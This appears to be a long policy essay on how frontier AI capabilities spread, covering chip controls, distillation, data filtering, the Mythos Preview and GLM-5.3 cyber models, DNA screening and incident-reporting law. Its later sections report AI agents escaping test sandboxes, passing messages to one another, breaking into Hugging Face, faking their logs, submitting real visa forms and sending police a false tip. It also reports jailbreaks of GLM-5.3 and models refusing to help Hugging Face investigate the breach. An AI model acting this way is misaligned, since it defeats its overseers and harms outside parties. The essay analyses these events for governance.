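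Critics of the controls have long warned that they would push China to build its own chip industry. China is building one, but it cannot yet meet demand even at home. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad. According to the news site TechNode, DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips were already handling a substantial part of the live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. This is an advance because every Huawei chip that serves users can free an Nvidia chip for training, but it does not show that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's for training a frontier model.

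### Why the models are only months behind

Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, by the writer Dan Wang, says the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China but a lead of only six to nine months in AI models. That lead is shorter than the earlier formula for a follower's wait would suggest. If China's best developer had a seventh of the leader's budget for a training run, and the cost of a capability fell by a factor of 3 each year, the developer would be 21 months behind. Even if the cost fell tenfold each year, the wait would be 10 months.

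The main explanation is that a country doesn't use all its computing power for one model. American companies use much of theirs to serve customers and run experiments, and several train competing models. Horinger alone has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, which is within Barnett's range of 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a frontier training run, so China has enough for a few very large runs. Chinese developers also benefit from published research and distillation.

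Total computing power matters more for what happens after training. It determines how many people can use a model, how many copies can work at once, and how many ideas researchers can test. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) made this argument. It predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but said the larger American stock of chips would still be a great advantage for the economy and national security.

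For an open-weight model, though, most of the computing power can come from the people who download it. A Chinese developer has to train the model once, and its users then supply their own chips, which are often American. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, observes that American cloud infrastructure gives Chinese models a platform to spread. So the chip controls can seriously hold back China's AI industry and still do very little to keep a Chinese model's capabilities from a criminal in another country.

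### How much distillation explains

American AI companies forbid competitors to train on their models' answers and close accounts they suspect of doing so. Since o1, OpenAI has also hidden most of its models' intermediate reasoning, partly for competitive reasons. The 2026 allegations, which involve thousands of fraudulent accounts, suggest that these measures make distillation harder but don't prevent it.

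In November, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report, which concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models through distillation. Dodge and Hochberg, who want much stricter controls, say that DeepSeek "almost certainly" trained on the outputs of Western models. People who know the Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation is one factor among several.

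The amounts of data involved are compatible with either view. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported contained 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words that a model processes), the total would be 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. That would be far too little to replace pre-training. But post-training uses much less data, and a stronger model's answers can make a big difference there.

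DeepSeek measured this difference in 2025 using its reasoning model, R1. It trained one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's answers and another of the same size by trial and error. The first solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition, and the second solved 47.0%. The comparison used fairly small models in an area where answers are easy to check. DeepSeek thought that going beyond the current frontier would still require stronger base models and more trial-and-error training.

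Distillation worked less well in an older experiment. In 2023 Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but the models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style and improved little at tasks that the copied answers did not cover. The two experiments are consistent if distillation is good at drawing out skills for which a model already has the groundwork but bad at supplying that groundwork. Distillation would then explain a lot about results on reasoning benchmarks but much less about the whole cost of building a model.

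The estimates also differ because people count different things. Developers distil their own models, and text written by American models is all over the internet, where any developer may collect it by accident. Including both gives a higher estimate of distillation's contribution than counting only fraudulent accounts. Motives may also matter, since American officials and companies want support for tougher rules and Chinese developers want credit for their own work. Settling the matter would require training the same frontier model with and without the disputed data, which nobody outside these companies can do.

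Even if a ban stopped most distillation, a single company that distilled an American model and published the resulting model would pass on the gain to everyone, including competitors whose accounts the American company had closed.

### Stolen and leaked weights

Known thefts from leading AI companies have involved secrets other than model weights. In January 2026, for example, a US jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing documents about the company's AI supercomputers. No theft of frontier weights has been confirmed, but that is weak evidence of good security, because a company might not notice a theft or might keep quiet about it.

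Weights have leaked after developers shared them with outsiders. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted a copy online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of one of its models. As far as anyone can tell, companies that kept weights on their own servers have protected them much better.

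### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a published model

Because users can remove the safeguards on an open-weight model, some researchers have tried to prevent it from learning dangerous material in the first place. In the most thorough public test, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed documents about biological threats. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, then a small AI classifier to select which of those to remove. This filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

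The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Because a model can sometimes guess the answers from their wording, they also used a version that made guessing harder. The filtered models scored close to chance and did as well as the others on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best existing safeguards added after pre-training.

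However, the filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in a prompt, for instance through a search tool. GLM-5.2 also has more than a hundred times as many parameters as these models, and a larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from related subjects. Finally, a written test doesn't measure how much harder filtering would make the laboratory work.

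A 2026 follow-up, Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. This did less damage to the models' knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Filtering also worked better as the models grew. The largest model would have needed about 7,000 times as much computing power to reach a given level of medical ability from the filtered data as from the full data, though it was still far smaller than a frontier model.

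Filtering training data looks more promising for biology than for hacking. Detailed knowledge of pathogens makes up a small part of the data, and most users will never need it. The ability to attack software comes largely from general programming skill, as the Anthropic team found with Mythos Preview, so a developer cannot filter it out without ruining the model for programmers. Filtering protects the public only if every developer of a capable open-weight model does it, because a terrorist would need only one unfiltered model of the same quality. A legal requirement in the main producing countries could reduce the chance of one appearing.

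### When businesses already depend on the models

The two House committees looked at a different group of users, American companies, and obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. All three had adopted Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, good enough and easy to adapt. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that one of them also summarises some 250,000 support cases and calls. It also reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

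Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers or signed a contract with them. Such adoption is hard to track because there is no sale for a government to record. A company can also adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into a product, and the product's buyers may never learn where the model came from.

The committee chairs compare US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models with the earlier use of Huawei and ZTE telephone equipment. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the chairs' warning that removing Chinese models later would also take years and cost taxpayers billions.

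The evidence from the companies is less dramatic. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model would take six months, but that model was part of a larger system. Models are software, so replacing one doesn't require removing physical equipment. But engineers have to find every copy first, test a replacement, and rebuild whatever they had adapted to the old model's behaviour. If thousands of products contain unlabelled copies, finding them could well take longer than replacing them.

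Companies that use Chinese models also come to depend on getting later versions. The report says some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A company could keep using the weights it already has, but they would gradually fall behind newer models. The chairs want the United States to develop its own competitive open-weight models, find out which Chinese models are in use, and bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

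These measures might protect American companies and agencies from hidden faults in a model, or from a supplier that answers to a foreign government. They would not keep a dangerous capability from people who wanted to misuse it, because they would ignore a procurement rule. An American open-weight model of the same quality would spread that capability just as widely.

### Delay, numbers and little effect

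Keeping the weights private has probably done the most to delay the spread of frontier capabilities. Unless a company publishes or loses its model, others have to build their own, which so far has taken even the best Chinese developers several months. Measures against distillation may lengthen the delay, but nobody has measured well by how much. Filtering can delay the misuse of biological knowledge until someone publishes an equally good unfiltered model.

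Chip controls mostly limit the scale of AI work in China. They leave the country with fewer large data centres, fewer copies of its models running at once and less computing power for experiments, and they may limit how many Chinese companies can train frontier models. This is a considerable achievement if the goal is to limit a rival state's military or economic power. It also depends on continued political support, since legal sales of three million H200s would amount to more than four times Epoch's median estimate of everything smuggled up to the end of 2025.

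Chip controls do little to stop a small group that wants a fixed capability once a good enough open-weight model is available, as in Toner's example of eight chips in a basement. Even the 760-chip threshold for rented computing power is far above the number needed to run one copy of a model. Removable safeguards will stop only careless or unskilled users.

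## Using a delay to strengthen defences: the case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. As Chmura (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, the company instead launched Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model for defence. Anthropic expected other developers to build models with the same abilities, and it wanted the makers of important software to fix its flaws before that happened. This was an attempt to use what Toner calls the adaptation buffer. That buffer ended in August, when an open-weight model with similar skills appeared.

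According to Anthropic's announcement, the founding partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model.

Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor was short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later in April. Digital Watch reported in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* that it was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. But GPT-5.5 was a closed model, so from April to August people outside Glasswing could get something close to Mythos Preview's abilities only under a company's supervision.

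The US government made the delay less useful to defenders. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) write in *The Next Mythos Moments* that the White House reportedly stalled Anthropic's plan to give more firms access, partly because computing power was scarce. In June the administration banned access to Mythos worldwide, then lifted the ban at the end of the month. The ban shortened the head start of any defender who lost access.

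### Z.AI's two-week delay

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3*, an article for the German site KIberblick, that the company said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, and that it wanted to strengthen its protections before releasing the weights. In the meantime, selected security firms could use the model in controlled settings. Z.AI published the full weights on 28 August. It had already released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026).

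*智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Z.AI used the two weeks for an additional safety evaluation. The licence requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue that want to offer the model as a service. This may influence large cloud companies, but criminals will ignore it. Z.AI acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people used or modified the model after release.

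The delay does not seem to have produced strong safeguards. In simulated tests for Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. None of these methods worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Even much better refusals might not have lasted long once users could retrain the model.

### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

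On 29 September Fasano and colleagues wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to an article about Anthropic's warning for the web-hosting company Donweb (Blanco, 2026). That difference could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has an interest in how people see this result. If GLM-5.3 is dangerous, Anthropic's caution in April looks wise and its better-guarded models look like the responsible choice. But a company that wanted only to promote its products would be unlikely to announce that a free model had nearly caught up with one it had recently thought too dangerous to sell.

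Government testers have confirmed part of Anthropic's account. On 17 September, CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 first in cyber skills among open-weight models, but did not rank it against Mythos Preview. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own tests on 30 October. It found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at building attacks as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞 in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

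Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, shows a similar jump. Its comparison uses closed models that came out after Mythos Preview:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (attacking real flaws) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (tasks solved out of 869, six-hour limit) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

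Even if GLM-5.3 had matched what Anthropic withheld in April, the closed models' large lead at building attacks suggests that the best closed models had improved further by August.

### How long the delay lasted

Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, 143 days (about 4.7 months) after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Z.AI had announced its model at 129 days, but it could still monitor or refuse users until it published the weights.

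Barry found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, which is longer than the whole 4.7-month interval. Barry's figure comes from Epoch's cyber index, which combines many tests and still rated GLM-5.3 below Mythos Preview. The 4.7 months is how long it took for an open-weight model to match Mythos Preview's rate of building complete attacks unaided, an especially worrying capability.

If open-weight models stayed six to seven months behind, one that matched Mythos Preview on the whole index would have been due between early October and early November. Defenders are safer planning around the shorter interval, because an attacker doesn't need a model that is good at everything.

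Anthropic also had the model before it announced it, so it could have lengthened the head start by letting defenders begin earlier.

### A large gain without a new base model

Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, according to CAISI's assessment of the model, and announced GLM-5.3 only 59 days later. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.AI attributes every improvement to post-training.

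*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Z.AI put the model in simulated workplaces, gave it long programming tasks and rewarded it for solving them. Z.AI's engineers could not build enough of these environments, so AI agents built many of them. Another agent checked that each task was possible and graded the answers. Z.AI accepted a grader's verdicts only if the grader passed a correct solution and failed an unfinished one.

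Some of the training tasks rewarded the model for finding security flaws, so this part of the result was intentional. Z.AI says the cyber skills grew faster than it expected, with the largest gains in building attacks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had acquired similar skills without any training aimed at them, which suggests that a developer who left out the security tasks might still produce much of the same ability through general programming practice.

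This is awkward for rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion of them at a time, so reaching the threshold would take

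10²⁵ / (6 × 40 billion) ≈ 42 trillion tokens.

The threshold is nearly three times the compute DeepSeek used to train V3. A developer could plausibly build a model of this kind without reaching it, although regulators can also designate a model on other grounds.

Lawmakers can count post-training compute towards the total, as California's 2025 law on frontier AI does for its higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. This stops developers from avoiding the rule by splitting the work into stages. But it wouldn't reveal a jump like the one from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, because both models would probably fall on the same side of the threshold. Regulators who want to notice such a jump need to test each important new version, even when the base model is old.

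The limit on training runs that Barnett considers has a similar weakness. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so other companies could have tried the same kind of post-training without Z.AI's help. They would have needed skilled engineers and a lot of computing power, but not the resources to train a base model that large.

### What defenders did with the months

Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That is 57 a day, even if the search lasted from 7 April to the date of that report. Someone then has to confirm that each flaw is real, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and release it, and users have to install it.

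In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that over 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found with Mythos Preview were still unpatched, so they could describe only a few. But Leicht and Phillips-Robins name Mozilla and the security company Palo Alto Networks as defenders who used the model to find and patch flaws before attackers could exploit them. They think a few weeks' lead time might have been enough.

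That may be right for a company like Mozilla, which controls both its browser's code and its updates. It is less likely to be right for a water company whose equipment runs software from a supplier that has closed. Suppose, for illustration, that software makers had repaired 6,000 of the 10,000 flaws by 28 August and that each repair had reached 70% of the affected machines. On average, a machine would have been protected from 42% of the flaws in its software. Finding another 1,000 flaws would have protected machines less than installing the existing repairs on more of them.

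Z.AI's search suggests that many flaws remained. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reports the company's claim that the model had found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including one in code written 40 years ago. Axios adds that over 1,000 were of high or critical severity and that some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The Linux Foundation was a Glasswing partner. Some of Z.AI's discoveries may be flaws that Glasswing had found but nobody had yet repaired. Either way, after four months of work by well-equipped defenders, widely used software still had serious flaws that a model of this class could find.

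Repairs also create a risk if the corrected code is public before users receive the update, as in Epoch AI's Firefox study. Defenders have long known this, but at about $1,000 per release, many more attackers can now afford to act on a published repair, and each repair from Glasswing gave them another to work from.

Software makers can respond by releasing updates sooner after the corrected code appears, or by keeping that code private until the update is ready. The second option is difficult for open-source projects, whose volunteers work in public. Neither option helps users who put off installing the update. In April, Chmura expected more attacks in the coming months on known flaws in widely used software that people had not yet patched. How long Anthropic withheld the model makes little difference to users who still haven't installed a repair released in May.

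### Who was left outside

The most obvious complaint about Glasswing is that it helped large firms first. Apple and Microsoft already had excellent security teams, while a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a popular piece of code had to wait.

It made sense to start with the large firms because a few dozen organisations can protect a very large number of people. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, for example, a clinic that has never heard of Glasswing can get the fix through an ordinary update. But these organisations cannot fix the clinic's old scanner, its weak passwords or the booking system that a local contractor wrote, and an attacker can use a model to look for weaknesses in all of these.

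OpenAI has made several proposals for reaching more defenders. Its president, Greg Brockman, wrote *The Defender's Window* in August, after OpenAI's own test agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The piece urges organisations to improve their security with "unprecedented speed". OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warns that AI-enabled attacks will become much more widespread within months and that places at risk include hospitals and water treatment plants.

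The best-funded proposal is $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to Daybreak, OpenAI's defensive programme. OpenAI invites state and local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to register their interest. These are mostly groups that a programme built around large technology firms would miss. But even if the whole subsidy went to the United States' roughly 90,000 local governments, each would receive only about $11,000 on average. The subsidy also pays for the use of a model, and a town with no security staff may have nobody to act on what the model finds.

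*The defender's window is closing* also describes how OpenAI protects its own systems. Its "Defense Factory" automatically and continuously finds, confirms and fixes flaws. Teams at Cloudflare, Ramp and Google are exploring the same approach. The approach suits companies that write and run their own software, because they can keep using newer models as attackers' models improve. It is less suited to a power company, which may have to wait for a supplier to fix a flaw and then for a day when it can safely shut the equipment down.

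OpenAI sells the kind of defensive service it says everyone urgently needs, and free use now may bring paying customers later. Its advice could still be right, but a public body might do better to spend the same money on replacing old equipment or on a few engineers shared among several towns.

### Proofs that remove whole classes of flaws

Formal verification can give a stronger guarantee than searching for flaws one at a time, which never shows that none are left. Engineers state precisely what a program must never do, such as read memory it shouldn't, and then prove mathematically that it never does. A separate program checks every step of the proof.

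Engineers have rarely used formal verification because it takes so much expert work. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs first, because the code violated the property to be proved.

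Such a proof remains useful when attackers get better models. If a library really cannot make a certain kind of memory error, an attacker with next year's model cannot exploit one either. Proving this is therefore a more lasting use of an adaptation buffer than making individual repairs.

But a proof covers only what the engineers chose to prove. One result shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error if they do one thing at a time and their input stays below a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs, or mistakes such as giving a stranger the administrator's password. The proof also relies on assumptions about the tools and hardware that run the program. The 123 libraries are a tiny fraction of the software in use, although choosing the most widely used ones would protect many products at once. Users also have to install the verified version,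 as with any other fix.

### DNA screening and the slower pace of biological defence

Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe Mythos as, in some ways, an easy case. A software company can distribute a patch worldwide in a day. Vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for detecting new pathogens take far longer, so a five-month delay would achieve much less in biology. They recommend starting on these biological defences before a dangerous model appears.

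DNA synthesis screening is one of the defences they mention, and Toner also suggested it. Many laboratories order DNA from companies that make it to specification. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. This works whether the customer got advice from a closed model, an open-weight one or a textbook, because somebody still has to make the physical DNA even if AI designed the sequence.

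Screening of DNA orders remains incomplete. Members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, but a customer can look for a company that doesn't. A 2024 US framework required researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 the Trump administration ordered a replacement within 90 days but missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory. Laboratories could also avoid screening by using machines to make DNA themselves, unless those machines screen too.

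The quality of screening varies too. In an FBI-approved test in 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 companies, and 36 shipped the DNA. The pieces were harmless separately, and a legitimate laboratory might have had a reason to order them, but the result shows how much a determined buyer could have obtained.

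Screening software can also improve quickly when somebody finds a weakness. In an October 2025 study in *Science*, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues found that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past several screening programs. They told the makers privately and waited for updates before publishing. The updated programs caught an average of about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work. As with Glasswing, defenders learned of the weakness first, but here only a few suppliers had to install the fix.

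A government could therefore strengthen biological defence a lot by requiring every DNA synthesis company to screen its orders and by testing how well the screening works. This would hinder novices who have a capable model but no laboratory supplier who knows them, the group that advocates of nonproliferation worry about most. It would not stop someone who already had a dangerous pathogen or took one from nature.

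### Whether the delay was needed, and whether it worked

Some security specialists doubt that withholding Mythos Preview mattered so much. Axios reported in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models, which are often costlier and harder to get. The security firm Aisle claimed that its system of AI agents outperformed Mythos in several tests. If these claims are right, defenders outside Glasswing were less disadvantaged than they seemed. Skilled attackers would have been less disadvantaged too, so the delay would mainly have held back people who needed a model to do most of the work.

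Another objection is that safeguards strict enough to stop attackers will sometimes stop the victims of an attack as well. When Hugging Face investigated the breach by OpenAI's agents, the leading US models refused to help because their safeguards flagged the work as suspicious, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. Somebody dealing with a breach can't wait a week for a company to approve an application.

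Vetted access could solve this problem for organisations that apply in advance, but many small ones won't. The incident is a good argument for letting defenders have open-weight models, but a weaker one for releasing the most capable models immediately. GLM-5.2 was good enough for this work even though its cyber skills were about four months behind the frontier, so a temporary delay in releasing frontier weights need not prevent this kind of use.

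Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, found that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 as of 6 October, more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. It is also some evidence against the most frightening predictions, which were that attacks would begin almost at once.

The absence of reported attacks could have several explanations, though. A month is a short time, and criminals may need longer to build new tools into their operations. Investigators also often cannot tell which model an attacker ran on a private machine. In the week that Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, Axios reported that researchers at the security firm Dream had found an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. Glasswing may also have repaired the flaws that criminals would have exploited first,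 in which case the absence of attacks would be a sign of success.

We can't observe what would have happened if Mythos Preview had gone on open sale in April 2026. Even the 10,000 vulnerabilities have no baseline, because defenders would have found some of them with GPT-5.5 or older tools. Anthropic could have allowed a better comparison by dividing suitable projects into two groups by lottery and giving the second group access a month or two after the first. Independent testers could then have searched both groups' software for serious flaws just before the second group got access. Some defenders would have had to wait, but that was already happening because places were limited.

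A column in Lawfare calls the effort to keep such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should prepare for a time when everyone can run one on a desktop computer. GLM-5.3 still needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to Cornelißen, which is far more than an ordinary desktop has. But users can rent larger machines, and Hugging Face's page for the model has shown about 410,000 downloads in a single month. Anthropic could decide in April who would have access to Mythos Preview, but by September neither Z.AI nor any government could control who had GLM-5.3. Defenders who had not used those five months had to make their repairs when attackers could already run a similar model.

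## Transparency and incident reporting

Defenders could use the months before GLM-5.3 only because Anthropic told them in April what Mythos Preview could do. If the company had withheld the model for just as long without saying so, few software makers would have known to hurry. People who doubt that anyone can stop a capability from spreading therefore care a great deal about disclosure. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only some months, so defenders can use an honest account of what closed models can do to predict what criminals will be able to download.

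Lawmakers can also use this information to decide what rules to write. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that rules written too early may lock in bad policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see California's disclosure law as a way to gather evidence in the meantime. Companies design their own safety practices and publish them, and the state checks their claims.

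### Who learns what

Disclosure rules differ in whom they inform. When a company publishes its safety policy and test results, anyone can read them, including competitors and attackers. A regulator learns from registration which models exist and whom to contact about them. In the EU, for example, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model reaches the compute threshold for systemic risk. An incident report usually goes to a government agency in confidence and describes something that has already gone wrong. Whistleblower protection lets an employee tell the authorities, without being punished, about anything the company left out.

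A hospital preparing for attacks benefits most from published test results, because it may never see an incident report. A regulator who suspects that a company's tests missed something will learn more from incident reports and the company's employees.

### The rules in late 2026

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will help make a weapon, commit a crime unsupervised or escape control, and so contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. They must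 also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model and, about every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the models they use internally.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident count only once harm has occurred: a theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that leads to death or injury, and a catastrophe of the kind just described. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

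New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The state legislature rewrote it in early 2026 to match California's law more closely, but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The 72-hour deadline runs from the moment a company determines that an incident has occurred (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). A company that is slow to decide therefore has more time to report.

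The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and others have signed, sets deadlines of two days for reporting a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
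|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Training compute | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" (2 to 15 days under the code) |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

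Illinois has passed a similar law, which also requires outside audits. The federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but by autumn 2026 Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law that could override it, and no other federal law had displaced any of these state rules. If Congress did pass a comprehensive law, it would override SB 53. California and New York can also let companies follow a suitable federal reporting standard, if one appears, instead of the state's own.

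### What the break-in at Hugging Face revealed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models that were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. The models got round both limits and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a timeline of what people inside the company knew. In late May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for others and cases of forbidden internet access. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI's security team opened an incident and closed the routes it knew about, but its leaders did not realise that the agents had been communicating. OpenAI resumed the tests, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July and got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July.

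Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. OpenAI did not reveal until the end of July that an agent had also got into accounts at four other services (eSecurity Planet, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, 2026). Outsiders first learned of the warning signs from May in the full technical report on 26 August, three months after the internal team had seen them.

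California did not require OpenAI to report any of this. State officials told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had been killed or injured. Some agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which sounds like the deception the law describes, but a developer must also decide whether the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. The research group LawAI argues that no developer can make that judgement with confidence.

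OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains why it is unclear whether it had to. The AI Act counts "serious harm to property" as a serious incident, but this probably means physical property. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind companies or courts. The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. The best argument for a duty to report is that GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale on 9 July, also took part. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of code, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

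A shorter deadline would have made little difference, because OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident one day after discovering it. A duty to report the signs in May might have done more. If a 15-day deadline had run from 26 May, when an agent first reached the internet, a report would have been due on 10 June, a month before the agents attacked Hugging Face. The report would have helped only if somebody had understood what the internal team had seen and told the people responsible for security. Having to write it might have forced somebody to do that.

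### Anthropic's report in October

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. One was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them. In July, another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October.

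The police criticised a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so even a report on the day of discovery would have reached the police only in late September. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't speed up detection, and may discourage companies from looking hard for incidents. LawAI therefore wants California to also require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

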